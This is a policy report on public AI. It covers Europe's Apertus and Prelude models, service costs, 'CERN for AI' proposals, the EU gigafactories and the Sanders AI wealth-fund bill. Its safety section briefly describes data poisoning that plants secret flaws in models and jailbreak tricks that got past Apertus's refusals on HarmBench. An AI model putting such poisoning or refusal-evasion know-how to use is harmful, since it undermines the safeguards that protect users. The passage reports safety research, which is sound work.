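OpenEuroLLM's first official model is smaller and less finished. OpenEuroLLM's *Prelude 9B* describes a model with about 9 billion weights, trained on roughly 10 trillion tokens using 1,024 GPUs of Leonardo, a European supercomputer in Italy. At six operations per weight per token, training took about 5.5 × 10^23 operations, a twelfth of the total for the larger Apertus model. The training data spans 35 languages, but English, mathematics and code make up 80 percent of it. The design closely follows Alibaba's Qwen 3.

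The consortium has published Prelude's weights, earlier saved versions, training logs, code, test results and the data for the main phase of training, but has yet to release the data from the final phase. It describes the model as competitive in English with other fully open models of its size, and as among the strongest of the open models it compared on multilingual tests.

Prelude is a base model, trained only to predict the next token. It may answer a question or continue with a list of similar ones, as such text often does. It has no refusal behaviour, so it will continue a dangerous request as readily as a recipe. OpenEuroLLM warns against deploying it as a chatbot without further training and safety measures. A version that follows instructions should come out within weeks, and a model with 32 billion weights is in training.

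### What it costs to run a service

Developers turn a base model into an assistant by training it further and then testing the result. They show the model many examples of good answers, then have it produce several answers of its own and train it towards the better ones. For Apertus, this training covered 149 languages. This stage needs much less computing than the original training but a lot of skilled work.

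The assistant also needs software around it to find documents, check facts and block abuse. Liip's tool gave a wrong figure for Zurich's population partly because its search component had not picked the most recent source. The Apertus team did not try to make its model resist prompts designed to elicit bad behaviour, and leaves that to whoever runs the service.

The largest recurring cost is likely to be hardware. Running a model takes about two operations per weight for each token. If a million people a day each ask a 70-billion-weight model ten questions, and each exchange involves 2,000 tokens, the service must perform 2.8 × 10^21 operations a day. If each chip runs at 10 percent of its rated peak, which is plausible for this kind of work, the service needs about 325 H100-class chips on average and perhaps 1,000 to cover busy hours. At $2 an hour each, 1,000 chips cost about $17.5 million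 a year, more than the main Apertus training run cost.

For 100 million daily users, the same calculation gives about $1.75 billion a year. That is slightly more than the entire budget Sanders and colleagues had in mind, and it would leave nothing to train the next model. Models that reason at length or work as agents use many more tokens per request, so a service that people would choose over ChatGPT could cost several times as much.

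The Swiss project shares this burden. CSCS runs Apertus 1.5 for its own users and, through them, for Swiss academics. Proton, a Swiss technology company, offers it to the public in its Lumo assistant. According to *Apertus partners with Proton's Lumo AI assistant* (Anchisi, 2026), the arrangement also gives the researchers direct feedback from real-world use for the first time. For a year, the Swiss team had worked without such feedback, which commercial labs get from their users every day.

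### Is any fully open model near the frontier?

In a 2025 white paper, the Bertelsmann Stiftung, a German foundation, and Open Future, a European think tank, say public AI should aim to keep at least one fully open model close to the frontier. This would be insurance in case a company that gives away its weights today keeps its next model closed, which would leave everyone who relied on its releases with an ageing version.

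Neither European model meets this goal. Federico Magnolfi of Artificialy, a Ticino firm that works with Apertus and generally likes it, told Ibrahim that the first version was about two years behind the best American models when it came out. Version 1.5 has helped, but the model still trails open-weight models at working as an agent. The best of those now come from Chinese companies and are themselves some months behind the frontier. Prelude is further away because it is a small base model. Imanol Schlag, a leader of the Apertus project, says the project is "not about competing with frontier models from private companies". OLMo 2, another fully open model, was also well behind the leading open-weight models in the Apertus team's tests.

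More money could not close whatever part of this gap comes from openness itself. Leslie Teo of AI Singapore points out that a fully open project has to do without some data, which affects performance. The opt-outs removed only a small share of Apertus's text, though publishers with high-quality writing are probably more likely than others to opt out. OLMo 2 is also fully open and has less than half as many weights, yet it beat Apertus in knowledge, mathematics and science, so full openness cannot explain all of Apertus's weakness. The Apertus team attributes the model's results in mathematics and programming to its lack of an extra stage of reinforcement learning, in which developers reward a model for correct answers. Most competing models had gone through this stage, and a public project can add it without keeping anything secret.

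Computing power is a harder problem. A training run of 10^26 operations, more than most of Anthropic's 2026 models took, is about 15 times as large as the main Apertus run. At the same efficiency, it would occupy every GPU on Alps for about 11 months, and other Swiss scientists would have to wait to use them. Apertus already takes up a significant share of the country's public computing, and Lavrovsky acknowledges that people disagree about this. At $2 per GPU-hour, the run would cost about $180 million, which a group of European governments could afford. They would also need to pay for the experiments that come before it, and then repeat the whole process when the frontier advanced.

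None of the current funding is on that scale. The computer scientist Philippe Cudré-Mauroux told Swissinfo that Switzerland spends little on AI development compared with most of its industrialized neighbours. OpenEuroLLM (2026) reported in March that the project has time on four European supercomputers for the rest of its term but will need more. Current AI, a partnership meant to give public-interest AI steadier support, launched at the Paris AI summit in February 2025 with $400 million in pledges from governments, foundations and companies. That would pay for about two training runs of 10^26 operations, but the partnership also has to fund other work, such as open datasets.

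A less ambitious goal would be to keep one fully open model as capable as the best open-weight models. That would provide most of the insurance, and judging by OLMo, a nonprofit could do it as well as a state. Either would still need far more computing power than Apertus or Prelude has had.

### Safety and the release of weights

Full openness allows safety research that weights alone do not. GeekRadar's *Prelude 9B opens a European AI model's training record* (2026) explains that a researcher who finds an odd behaviour in Prelude can search earlier saved versions for when it first appeared, then look up what was happening in training at that point. The Apertus team also planted a small set of artificial examples in its training data so that others could study data poisoning, in which an attacker hides text on the web to give future models a secret flaw. The planted examples are public, so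 outsiders know what to look for.

The drawback is that nobody can recall released weights. In June 2026 the US government could restrict access to Fable 5 because Anthropic controlled the machines that ran it. If someone finds a serious flaw in Apertus, the team can publish a corrected version, but people who have downloaded the old one can keep it. Anyone with the weights can also undo the safety training. Hernández-Cano and colleagues acknowledge this and say it is why they filtered the data before training. But their filters target personal details, abuse and text whose owners opted out, so they would not remove an ordinary virology paper.

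Apertus's safeguards are middling. On the HarmBench safety test, the larger model complied with 32 percent of harmful requests, compared with 39 percent for Llama 3.3 and 11 percent for Qwen2.5. It complied with 10 percent of direct requests, and most of its failures came from well-known tricks for getting around refusals. The team also tested by hand for help with weapons, medical disinformation and propaganda in less common languages, and found room for improvement but no reason to delay the release.

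That was probably the right decision, because more capable open-weight models were already free to download, so criminals would gain little from a weaker one. This may change first in cybersecurity. *Switzerland's open AI model could help guard the web* (Ibrahim, 2026) reports that models like Apertus could help defenders against faster and more autonomous attacks, but that criminals could exploit the same abilities. Defenders benefit from a model they can run privately on their own systems, but they still have to find and fix every important weakness because an attacker needs only one.

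The case for release therefore gets weaker as public models improve. If a frontier model were fully open, anyone could use its most dangerous abilities, including people whom a company would have cut off. Longtermists have good reason to oppose that version of public AI even if they like the idea of a public laboratory. Like other published research, fully open projects also speed up other developers a little. The Apertus team's changes to the model's design and training made small test models 30 to 40 percent more efficient to train.

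The public-option argument does not require any of this, because its baseline covers price, quality and ethical practice, not the release of weights. Sanders and colleagues want the public to have a say in how the agency licenses its models for sensitive uses such as policing, and the agency would struggle to enforce a licence on people who already had the weights. A public laboratory near the frontier could publish its data sources and test results, let outside researchers study the model on the laboratory's machines, and release the weights once private companies had released an equally capable model. Users would then have a public alternative, though not the fully open frontier model that Bertelsmann and Open Future want.

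## A European research centre modeled on CERN

The teams behind Apertus and Prelude share public supercomputers with other scientists and have budgets far below a frontier lab's. Many European researchers and politicians want a single, much larger and well-funded laboratory that would do for AI what CERN did for particle physics. People also use the phrase "CERN for AI" to mean a single worldwide developer that would replace all others. The European proposal would instead add one publicly controlled laboratory that works alongside AI companies.

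### How CERN works

CERN is a physics laboratory on the French-Swiss border near Geneva. Twelve countries founded it in 1954, when many of Europe's best scientists were leaving for the United States and no European country could afford to compete alone. Holger Hoos and Morten Irgens, who lead CAIRNE, a confederation of European AI laboratories, credit much of CERN's success to its founding treaty. A treaty binds later governments, so CERN can plan machines that take decades to design, build and use. *Building CERN for AI* (Petropoulos, Pataki et al., 2025) reports that member countries commit to at least seven years of funding, after which they can in theory withdraw.

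A council of the member states governs CERN. Each state sends one political and one scientific delegate but has a single vote, and most decisions need only a simple majority. Contributions depend on national income, so Germany pays far more than Portugal for the same vote. Hoos and Irgens think CERN's entirely public funding protects its decisions from private interests. Countries that don't want full membership can become associate members or observers.

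CERN's treaty bars it from military work and requires it to make its results generally available. Nearly all of its work happens in Geneva because a collider has to be built in one place. Researchers come from all over Europe and then take what they have learned back to their own universities and companies, which is how small member countries benefit from the money they contribute.

### A laboratory for trustworthy AI

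The Centre for Future Generations, a Brussels think tank, has published the most detailed proposal for an AI version of CERN. In its 2024 report, *CERN for AI*, Juijn, Pataki and colleagues argue that nobody yet knows how to make advanced AI safe and reliable. They doubt that AI companies will find out, because these companies mostly copy one another and avoid research that is likely to fail.

Their laboratory would make trustworthy AI its core mission and run three to ten research programmes at once. One might try to build systems mathematically proven to stay within set limits, and another might combine neural networks with explicit logical rules. A third candidate, interpretability, is less neglected because Anthropic already works on it, but Juijn and colleagues think further progress needs more computing power than universities have. Petropoulos and colleagues, who wrote the think tank's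 follow-up report, would accept a success rate of around 10 percent if the successes were big enough.

The 2024 report estimates the cost at €30 billion to €35 billion over three years. Its central estimate of €31.5 billion includes €13 billion for 200,000 Nvidia GB200 superchips, €5 billion for the links between them, €6.5 billion for buildings and cooling, €4.5 billion for staff, €1.5 billion for electricity and €1 billion for other operations. The report's own assumptions of 470 megawatts for three years at 7 cents per kilowatt-hour give an electricity cost of only about €0.9 billion, but 7 cents is cheap for Europe, so the €1.5 billion figure may be closer to the truth.

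American companies spend far more than the European laboratory would. Petropoulos and colleagues note that Microsoft alone planned to spend $80 billion on infrastructure in 2025. At $1.15 to the euro, the laboratory's three-year budget is about $36 billion, which OpenAI spends in roughly five months at its recent pace.

The laboratory would still have a lot of computing power. Juijn and colleagues want the chips on no more than five campuses, because spreading them across every member state would waste much of their capacity. A campus with 40,000 superchips would have 80,000 chips, each with a peak of about 2.5 × 10^15 operations per second. At 40 percent of that peak, the campus would reach 10^26 operations in about two weeks. Most of Anthropic's 2026 models took fewer operations than that, so the laboratory would probably lack unpublished methods and experienced staff more than chips.

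The budget allows an average of €500,000 a year for each of 3,000 people, which would help with hiring and partly answers Lockwood's objection about pay.

### How the laboratory would run

Petropoulos and colleagues base their proposed research structure on ARPA, the US defence research agency now called DARPA, rather than on CERN. ARPA picks unusually able programme directors, gives each a budget and a time limit, and lets them choose whom to fund, with little paperwork. In the European version, a new director would spend three months refining a plan and defending it before independent experts. If approved, the programme would run for five to seven years.

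At least a quarter of the spending on staff and computing would go to fundamental research, such as work on reliability and interpretability. The blueprint warns that without a fixed share, money would shift to work that produces quick results.

For security, the 2024 report uses a five-level scale from RAND, a US research organization. Level 1 stops amateurs, level 4 should stop most standard operations by leading state hackers but not their most determined ones, and level 5 might stop a top-priority operation by the most capable states. Most research would be at level 1 or 2 and open to outside partners. Dangerous models and sensitive work on cyber defence would be at level 3 or 4, with vetted staff and tightly controlled access to the model weights. Juijn and colleagues accept that the laboratory might need level 5 later, but it would need that level immediately if it caught up with the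 frontier.

The release rules also depend on how dangerous a model is. The laboratory would publish the weights of its early models. Once models became too risky to publish, it would license their weights to vetted companies, and it would run the most dangerous models only on its own machines. This is more cautious than Apertus's approach and seems about right.

Full membership would start with EU countries and close partners such as the UK, Switzerland and Canada. Representatives of their governments would form a board that appoints and can replace the executive director and approves major releases. Each country's voting power would depend partly on how much it had paid, and major decisions would need a large majority. Partial members would pay less and see only the less sensitive work. Companies could provide money and advice but would have no vote. Independent experts would carry out audits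 and publish parts of them.

This arrangement is only a little more accountable than a private lab. A voter in Estonia could influence the laboratory only through one small government out of about thirty, but no voter has even that much influence over Anthropic's trustees.

Benefit-sharing is the weakest part of the design. Member countries would hold something like shares, and the laboratory would earn money by licensing its models and charging for access to them. It could reinvest the income or return it to taxpayers. Juijn and colleagues think governments may have to borrow jointly to fund the laboratory, and that it should therefore pay for itself. But the main safety argument for a public laboratory is that it has no commercial reason to release a model early, and that would no longer be true if it had loans to repay and thirty finance ministries expecting a return.

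### What the EU has done instead

Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, promised in 2024 to propose a European AI Research Council that would pool resources as CERN does. At the AI summit in Paris in February 2025, she said she had launched the idea of a CERN for AI. Neither of the two programmes that have followed is a laboratory.

The smaller one is RAISE, the Resource for AI Science in Europe. The Commission described it in *A European Strategy for Artificial Intelligence in Science* (2025) and launched a pilot that November. ERA Portal Austria's *Commission unveils RAISE virtual institute to drive AI breakthroughs in science* (2025) puts the pilot's budget at €107 million. RAISE is a virtual institute that brings together computing time, data and research grants for scientists who stay at their own institutions. It mostly supports using AI in other sciences,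 but the European Commission's 2026 funding call *Apply AI* invites leading AI institutes to form a consortium for research on AI itself.

The pilot has about one three-hundredth of the budget that the Centre for Future Generations wanted. If the Commission spent the pilot's whole budget on computing at $2 per GPU-hour, it would get about 60 million hours, ten times what the main Apertus run used. That would be very useful to academics but far too little for a frontier lab.

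The larger programme is for AI gigafactories, very large data centres for training and running AI. The EuroHPC Joint Undertaking, through which the EU and participating countries buy supercomputers, opened bidding on July 30, 2026. EuroHPC JU's *The EuroHPC Joint Undertaking launches the AI Gigafactories Call* (2026) provides for up to seven gigafactories. Industry-led groups will build and operate the sites, and public bodies will act as an "anchor customer", promising to buy computing time so that investors can count on some income.

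ERA Portal Austria (2026) reports up to €10 billion in EU and national funding for AI gigafactories, which should attract at least €20 billion in private investment. eWeek's *EU Launches €10B Public Funding Push for Seven AI Gigafactories* reports that the EU would pay up to €500 million each for four sites and up to €1 billion each for three larger ones. The EU would therefore pay up to €5 billion in total, and national governments would have to provide the other half of the €10 billion. ITPro's *Applications open for EU AI gigafactories* reports that even the larger sites can get only €200 million of EU money in their first phase.

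Stan (2026) reported in *Europe opens bidding for seven AI ‘gigafactories’* that governments and investors had committed only about €1 billion of the planned €30 billion when the bidding opened. Most of the public share has to come from the EU's next long-term budget, which starts in 2028.

The timetable has slipped too. All bids were originally due on November 12, 2026. The deadline for the three larger sites moved to December 3. The deadline for the other four moved to February 4, 2027, because some governments need more time to approve their contributions, according to EuroHPC JU's *Call for tenders for the selection of Artificial Intelligence Gigafactory Consortia* (2026). Sites should open within 18 months of selection, so the first will probably open in the second half of 2028.

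The chips will come from American companies. The European Commission has signed letters of intent with AMD, Nvidia and Qualcomm to secure the supply, according to the Digital Skills and Jobs Platform's *EU AI Gigafactories call open until 12 November*. A US government that wanted to pressure Europe could therefore restrict the supply of chips instead of access to models.

If the private money arrives, Europe will spend €30 billion on the gigafactories, about as much as the think tank's CERN for AI would cost, but will get data centres without a research laboratory. Open Future's *The shaky sovereignty bet behind the EU's AI Gigafactories* (2026) quotes the tender's description of a "predominantly industrial, market-driven model". The public will influence what the machines do only as a large customer.

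### "Playing with words"

Hoos and Irgens accuse the Commission of using a popular idea's name for something else. CESAER's *Europe needs a pan-European research centre for artificial intelligence* (2026), a notice from a university association, links their article to a CAIRNE report of December 2025. Their article lists six features behind CERN's success: a treaty, independence, paired scientific and political delegates, stable long-term funding, a single site, and visiting researchers who return home. RAISE and the gigafactories have almost none of these. Hoos and Irgens want a coalition of willing countries to found a real research centre by treaty, without waiting for the Commission.

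They are right that the EU has not built a CERN, but the Centre for Future Generations' design would also fall short of several of their criteria. It takes private money, and it would be less independent of the Commission than a treaty organization because Petropoulos and colleagues prefer to set it up as a joint undertaking, a partnership under EU law like EuroHPC, which buys the supercomputers. Petropoulos and colleagues prefer this structure because it is faster to set up. EuroHPC was operating ten months after the Commission proposed it, while a treaty can take years to negotiate and ratify.

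EuroHPC is a mixed precedent for this route. Petropoulos and colleagues cite the EU's auditors, who found that it hired only 21 more people in 2023, for a total of 36. EuroHPC blamed this partly on the difficulty of recruiting rare specialists. The blueprint proposes avoiding the restrictive hiring rules that EuroHPC chose for itself, but a new body would need about eighty times as many people, many of whom would have offers from American labs.

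The Centre for Future Generations' *The RAISE trilemma*, a press release from October 2025, makes a more practical criticism. RAISE could give academics computing power, act as an ARPA-style agency that turns research into products, or become a frontier lab. The think tank argues that trying to do all three with one organization will probably undercut each of them:

- Computing power for academics is worthwhile, but Europe has few AI companies to build on the results, so much of the benefit may go abroad.
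- An ARPA-style agency has to decide quickly and take risks, while key decisions at RAISE will probably need the support of at least 14 member states.
- A frontier lab needs its own staff in one place, and far more money than the EU can easily provide before its next long-term budget.

The Commission has largely made the choice already, since its €107 million is enough only for the academic option. The think tank had hoped for more, arguing in *RAISE the bar*, its submission to the Commission, that a well-designed RAISE could become the research hub of a CERN for AI. That is still possible, but the pilot would have to grow a few hundredfold.

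### Airbus for AI

Tan, Jackson and colleagues (2025), in *Airbus for AI*, think CERN is the wrong model. They expect research consortia, including a CERN for AI, to produce papers and models that few people use, because consortia have little access to risk capital and no strong reason to make a good product. They prefer Airbus as a model. From the late 1960s, France and Germany, later joined by the UK and Spain, combined their aircraft industries to compete with Boeing and other American manufacturers. Britain made the wings, Germany the fuselage and Spain the tail, and France did the final assembly.

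The AI equivalent would be a "Public AI Company" owned by several middle-sized powers, such as Canada, Germany, Japan and the UK. Each country would contribute an existing company or public laboratory, such as Mistral in France, Cohere in Canada or the Barcelona Supercomputing Center. The company would pool their chips and experts, train the base models, and sell access through a single service. National partners would adapt the models to local languages and run them in local data centres, much as national airlines fly Airbus planes.

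The plan would start with ten people working for three months, with about $150,000 worth of computing, to build a first product from existing open models. Training a $2 billion frontier model could wait until there were customers. Tan and colleagues also want milestones, a planned shutdown if the company misses them, and no permanent national quotas. The planned shutdown is an advantage over a treaty organization, which governments design to be hard to close and which could keep spending long after it stopped being useful.

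Tan and colleagues probably underestimate how hard it is to sell AI. They report that Mistral's chatbot had less than 4 percent of the market in its home country, France, in 2025. Combining several companies with so little market share would not produce a strong one. They predict that a consortium would "immediately become a global contender", but the Apertus project had thousands of chips and a good team, and its model was still about two years behind the leading ones when it came out. Selling was also easier for Airbus, which had a small number of large customers, many of them state-owned airlines, and no competitors giving their products away.

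### How far the comparison with CERN holds

The plans differ mainly in who decides and who pays.

| Plan | Legal form | Who decides | Money | Location |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CERN | Treaty | Member states, one vote each | Public only | One site |
| Centre for Future Generations | EU joint undertaking | Member states, votes partly weighted by payment | €30–35 billion over three years, public and private | One research hub, one to five computing campuses |
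| RAISE pilot | EU research programme | Commission and member states | €107 million, public | A network |
| AI gigafactories | Purchase contracts | Industry-led groups | About €30 billion, one third public | Up to seven facilities |
| Airbus for AI | Joint company | Company managers, with state backing | Starts at about $150,000 of computing | National laboratories and companies |

CERN has no commercial rivals. It raced an American laboratory to find the Higgs boson, but the discovery would have been worth almost as much five years later. An AI model released two years behind its competitors is worth very little, because users already have something better.

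CERN's equipment also lasts longer than AI chips do. Its current collider started up in 2008, while Petropoulos and colleagues put the average life of AI chips at about four years, so members of a CERN for AI would have to replace most of their equipment every few years. The collider helps CERN recruit because physicists can't use one as powerful anywhere else, but AI researchers can choose among several companies with more chips than Europe's laboratory would have.

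Particle physics has little military use today, so CERN can admit many countries without asking what they will do with the results. AI that finds software flaws can help attackers as well as defenders, and the Centre for Future Generations wants its laboratory to work on cyber defence and intelligence gathering. Such projects would be hard to reconcile with CERN's rule against military work. They would also require secrecy, so the laboratory would have to vet staff and restrict some member countries' access.

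CERN loses almost nothing by publishing openly, since nobody can overtake it by reading its papers. A European AI laboratory that published its best training methods would help rivals with far more chips. It could still publish its safety research, test results and data sources, and withhold methods that mainly make models more capable. But safety and capability research overlap in practice, because a technique that makes a model more reliable also makes it more useful. The laboratory's managers would have to judge each case.

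Other features of CERN would work well for AI. The most useful is funding that a treaty protects for many years, because almost every public AI project so far has depended on a short grant or an annual budget. CERN's pairing of a scientist with a political delegate makes sense for a board that has to decide whether a model is safe to release. Visiting researchers would take knowledge of frontier AI back to universities and regulators, which have very little of it. A single research site is also worth copying, though the computers can be elsewhere.

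### Would it reduce risk or join the race?

The Centre for Future Generations makes a serious case that its proposed laboratory would improve AI safety. The laboratory would spend a quarter of its budget, about €2.6 billion a year, on fundamental research. That is probably far more than all the world's universities now spend on making advanced AI reliable, and AI companies could adopt whatever worked. Juijn and colleagues also hope that an unusually transparent public laboratory would push companies to be more open, at least if customers such as hospitals and governments preferred its models for their transparency.

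The rest of the budget is harder to defend on safety grounds. Petropoulos and colleagues want a laboratory that can one day "responsibly push the envelope of AI capabilities" on the world's most advanced systems. Reddel and Pataki, in *Why the Commission must think bigger on CERN for AI*, argue that the laboratory would avoid the dangerous competition among companies because its purpose is to serve society rather than shareholders, but they also warn that this may be Europe's last chance to catch up. Managers who believe that warning will also feel pressure to cut corners, whoever owns the laboratory.

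The closer the centre came to the frontier, the more it would add to the race. A laboratory two months behind OpenAI and Anthropic would give them a reason to hurry, while one two years behind would not. A laboratory that close would also be another place from which someone could steal a frontier model, and its security might not stop the most capable states. These risks might be worth taking if Europe then used its position to negotiate limits on development. Staff who had trained frontier models themselves would certainly help governments check whether others were keeping to an agreement. Some critics answer that a CERN for AI would distract from reaching such an agreement.

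A safer version would not try to catch up with the leading companies. It would be funded by treaty, pay no dividends, and build models large enough for serious safety research but never more advanced than those companies had already released. This would need only one campus. By the think tank's figures, a campus with 40,000 superchips would cost about €5 billion to build, and Open Future reports that the Commission expects a single gigafactory to cost at least €4 billion to €5 billion. The EU could in principle pay for one of the seven itself and put a laboratory in it. But Europe would still buy its best models from American companies, and most supporters of a CERN for AI want to end that dependence, so it is unclear who would campaign for this version.

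## A public share in AI companies: the Sanders bill and OpenAI's 5 percent offer

The European plans would build something new with public money, while the 2026 debate in the United States has been more about taking a public share of existing companies. Senator Bernie Sanders wants the public to own half of every large AI company. OpenAI has reportedly offered 5 percent of itself, and President Trump likes the general idea.

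Sanders published the *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act*, a US Senate bill, on June 18, 2026. The bill argues in its opening findings that AI gets its value from books, songs, computer code and conversations that people produced over generations, and that the public should therefore share in the wealth. It had no official cosponsors when it came out, according to Fortune (2026), and Roll Call (2026) described it as unlikely to pass a Republican Congress.

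### How the tax works

Companies would pay the tax in new shares rather than cash. Each would have to issue enough to give the Treasury 50 percent of the total. A company with a billion shares would issue another billion to the Treasury, halving every existing owner's percentage.

After what Sanders calls a one-time tax, a company must still give the fund one new share for every share it later issues to investors or staff. Suppose a company sells $10 billion of new shares. The fund pays nothing but owns half of the enlarged company, including half of the new cash. The new investors will insist on shares worth the full $10 billion they put in, so the earlier private owners lose $5 billion. They break even only if the company turns each dollar it raises into two dollars of value. The rule doesn't apply to loans, so companies would probably borrow more and sell fewer shares.

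The tax applies to any company with more than $200 million a year in gross receipts from AI. Receipts are sales rather than profits, so labs that lose money still qualify. The definition of AI business includes AI data centres, the chips and other hardware inside them, advanced robots, and models trained with at least 10^25 operations. American Action Forum's *An End to AI Competition?*, a critical analysis from a centre-right think tank, notes that this definition probably reaches beyond the leading firms. It certainly covers Nvidia. A smaller company near the threshold would also have an incentive to stop growing, because its owners keep the whole company at $199 million in AI sales but only half of it at $201 million. Crossing the threshold would make sense for them only if they expected the company to more than double in value.

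The bill would give companies with both AI and other businesses 90 days to split. The AI business could not share directors with a non-AI company, run joint ventures with one, or belong to one. Google would have to separate Google DeepMind, its data centres and its AI chips from its search engine. Amazon and Google would have to give up their stakes in Anthropic, and Microsoft its stake in OpenAI. If Google still has about 14 percent of Anthropic, that stake was worth roughly $210 billion at the listing price, more than twice what Anthropic raised from ordinary investors. Read literally, the rule might also stop banks and insurers from owning AI shares, because they are non-AI companies, though Sanders presumably doesn't intend that.

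Stalling would not help a company much. The tax is due at the deadline even if the split is unfinished, and a company that underpays owes 60 percent of its equity instead of 50.

### Half of the votes

The fund would receive shares of each class in proportion to those that already exist, so at a company where every share has one vote, it would have exactly half of the votes. It could block anything that needs a majority of all shares, but it would be one vote short of passing such a measure alone. Under Delaware law, which governs both Anthropic and OpenAI, most mergers and charter changes need that majority.

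The fund would often cast more than half of the votes, because many shareholders don't vote. If the owners of 80 percent of the other shares voted, the fund would cast 50 of every 90 votes, or 56 percent. Directors usually need only the most votes to win, so the fund could probably elect the whole board at a company with a simple share structure.

The leading labs have complicated share structures. Because the tax applies to each class of shares separately, Anthropic would apparently have to duplicate two special shares for the fund. The founders' share carries 50.1 percent of the votes, and the Long-Term Benefit Trust's share elects most of the board. The bill does not settle the result. The founders and the fund might each control half of the 50.1 percent, and the trust and the fund might deadlock over directors. If a court decided that Anthropic did not have to duplicate the special shares,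 the fund would get half of the ordinary shares but only about 25 percent of the votes.

OpenAI is a harder case still, because only its Foundation can appoint directors. The bill overrides any limit in a company's charter on issuing shares, but it does not change the charter's voting rules. If the Foundation's power comes from a class of shares, the fund would get half of that class. If the power is assigned to the Foundation by name, the public could own half of OpenAI without being able to choose any of its directors.

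The fund would influence companies mostly through the directors it put on their boards. Even with a majority of votes, it could not run a company day to day, because shareholders elect directors and approve large transactions, while managers decide when to release a model and how much to spend on testing it. Shareholders can normally sue directors who sacrifice the company's interests to some other cause, but the bill would let the fund's directors put public safety or worker welfare ahead of profit without that risk.

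### The commission

An Independent Commission for Democratic AI, inside the Treasury, would cast the fund's votes and choose its directors. The president would appoint its seven members with the Senate's consent. One would represent labour, another public safety or national security, and three would need experience in managing large funds, in AI, and in privacy. The chair and vice-chair would need no particular background. No more than four members could come from the same party. Members would serve five-year terms, and the president could dismiss them only for inefficiency, neglect or misconduct, though the Supreme Court has weakened such protections since 2020.

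Under the conflict-of-interest rules, members could not own AI shares, could not have worked for a covered company in the two years before joining, and could not take a job with one for five years after leaving.

*Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*, a press release from the senator's office, makes the lists of candidates sound more bipartisan than they would be. The Senate majority leader and the Speaker of the House would write all seven lists. For five of the seats, they would have to consult the chair and the senior minority member of a committee, but they would not need anyone's agreement. In 2026, Republican leaders would have proposed the names to Trump.

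The summary and the bill also differ on AI safety. The official summary, also titled *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act*, promises a member with "AI safety expertise". The bill requires experience in the "development, deployment, or governance" of AI systems, so a lab's former head of sales could probably qualify two years after leaving. Supporters who care about catastrophic risk should want that wording changed, since nobody else on the commission would need to know how AI systems work.

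The commission would have to promote worker welfare, public safety, fair competition, environmental sustainability and financial solvency. The bill does not rank these goals, so members could defend almost any vote by citing one of them. But they would have to publish all their votes at least quarterly and report each year on what they had advocated in boardrooms, excluding confidential company information. Voters could see much of what the commission was doing, though they could change its membership only slowly.

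Staffing would again be a problem, because the bill caps staff salaries at a federal pay grade worth about $185,000 a year. Lockwood's objection about government pay concerned people who build models, but a commission that wants to challenge a lab's managers also needs staff who understand what those managers tell it.

### The $1,000 payment

Sanders's office expects the fund to be worth $7 trillion and to pay out 5 percent a year. That is $350 billion, or $1,023 for each of about 342 million Americans. OpenAI and Anthropic, the two best-known labs, were valued at $852 billion and $965 billion at the time, so half of both would supply only about $0.9 trillion. The remaining roughly $6 trillion would have to come from chipmakers, data centres and the AI divisions of large technology companies.

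Finding the cash is a bigger problem. The fund would own shares and any income they produce, but payments to the public may not require it to sell shares, so the money would have to come from dividends. Companies pay the same dividend on every share, so they would have to pay $700 billion a year in total for the fund to receive $350 billion. Anthropic and OpenAI both made operating losses in the third quarter of 2026. Some of the other companies make enormous profits, but large technology companies typically pay dividends of less than 1 percent of their market value. At 1 percent, the yearly payment would be about $205 per person.

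The commission might be able to sell shares, because the bill only rules out payments that *require* a sale. Selling 5 percent a year would put $350 billion of shares on the market, nearly four times what Anthropic's public offering raised. The fund would also lose half its shares, and their votes, in about 14 years. Alternatively, the fund's directors could press for higher dividends, which would leave the companies with less to spend on data centres and research.

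The bill authorizes Congress to spend the 5 percent but does not release the money, so lawmakers would have to approve the spending in later legislation. They could spend the money on health care or housing rather than on cheques.

Sanders often cites the Alaska Permanent Fund, which invests the state's oil revenue and pays residents a yearly dividend. According to the bill, that dividend was $3,284 in 2022 and $1,000 in 2025. Alaska's fund has a wide range of investments and can sell them when it needs cash. Payments from a fund with shares in a single industry would probably vary even more.

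### Who would bear the losses

Sanders told the Associated Press that the public would lose nothing even if the AI bubble burst (Newsday, 2026). According to his press release, AI companies, not the federal government, would bear the losses if the companies lost value.

The government would pay nothing for its shares, so it could not lose its purchase money, and shareholders don't owe a failed company's debts. But the public would own half the shares and so bear half the loss when their price fell. If AI shares fell by 60 percent, the fund would shrink from $7 trillion to $2.8 trillion and the yearly payment from $1,023 to $409. By then Congress might have created a housing or health programme that depended on the larger amount.

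The bill also forbids the fund from rescuing a failing AI company, but Congress could still rescue one with other money. Kimball's (2026) newspaper column against the bill, *Bernie Sanders wants the government to own AI companies*, warns that the government would have an incentive to make sure these companies never fail. That seems right if AI shares are paying every voter $1,000 a year.

Lichtenberg (2026), in *MAGA hates AI, but Trump agrees with Bernie*, makes a related charge, calling a public stake in companies that burn tens of billions of dollars a year "a bailout in a blazer". That description doesn't fit the Sanders bill well, because the companies would receive nothing. It would fit a deal in which the government gave an AI company money in exchange for shares. The Financial Express reported in June that people had suggested this to Trump as one option.

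### OpenAI's offer and Trump's "partnership"

In April 2026, before Sanders published his own proposal, OpenAI proposed a public wealth fund that would give every citizen a stake in AI-driven growth. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, had already been privately promoting a government shareholding to Trump's officials. The Financial Times reported the size of the proposed stake in early July. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI has reportedly offered Washington a 5% stake worth $42.6bn* (2026), OpenAI would donate 5 percent of its shares to such a fund, and Anthropic, Google and Meta would give similar stakes. Quartz (2026) reports that the fund would resemble Alaska's. None of the other companies had signalled that it would take part, according to Tom's Hardware, and Anthropic had not discussed a stake with the White House, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic, White House Have Not Discussed Government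 Stake in Firm* (2026).

The table applies Sanders's 5 percent yearly payout to funds of different sizes. It ignores the problem of finding the cash.

| What the fund holds | Value | Yearly payment per American |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Half of all large AI companies, as Sanders estimates | $7 trillion | $1,023 |
| Half of Anthropic and OpenAI only, at November 2026 valuations | $1.375 trillion | $201 |
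| 5 percent of Anthropic and OpenAI, at November 2026 valuations | $137.5 billion | $20 |
| 5 percent of OpenAI only, at its March 2026 valuation | $42.6 billion | $6 |

The offer would therefore do very little for household incomes and would not give the public much control. The reported terms left open whether the stake would carry voting rights, and even with them, a 5 percent shareholder could not outvote OpenAI's Foundation. Sanders told the Associated Press that people like Altman and Trump may hope to "buy off the public". He and Altman met but remained far apart on the size of the stake.

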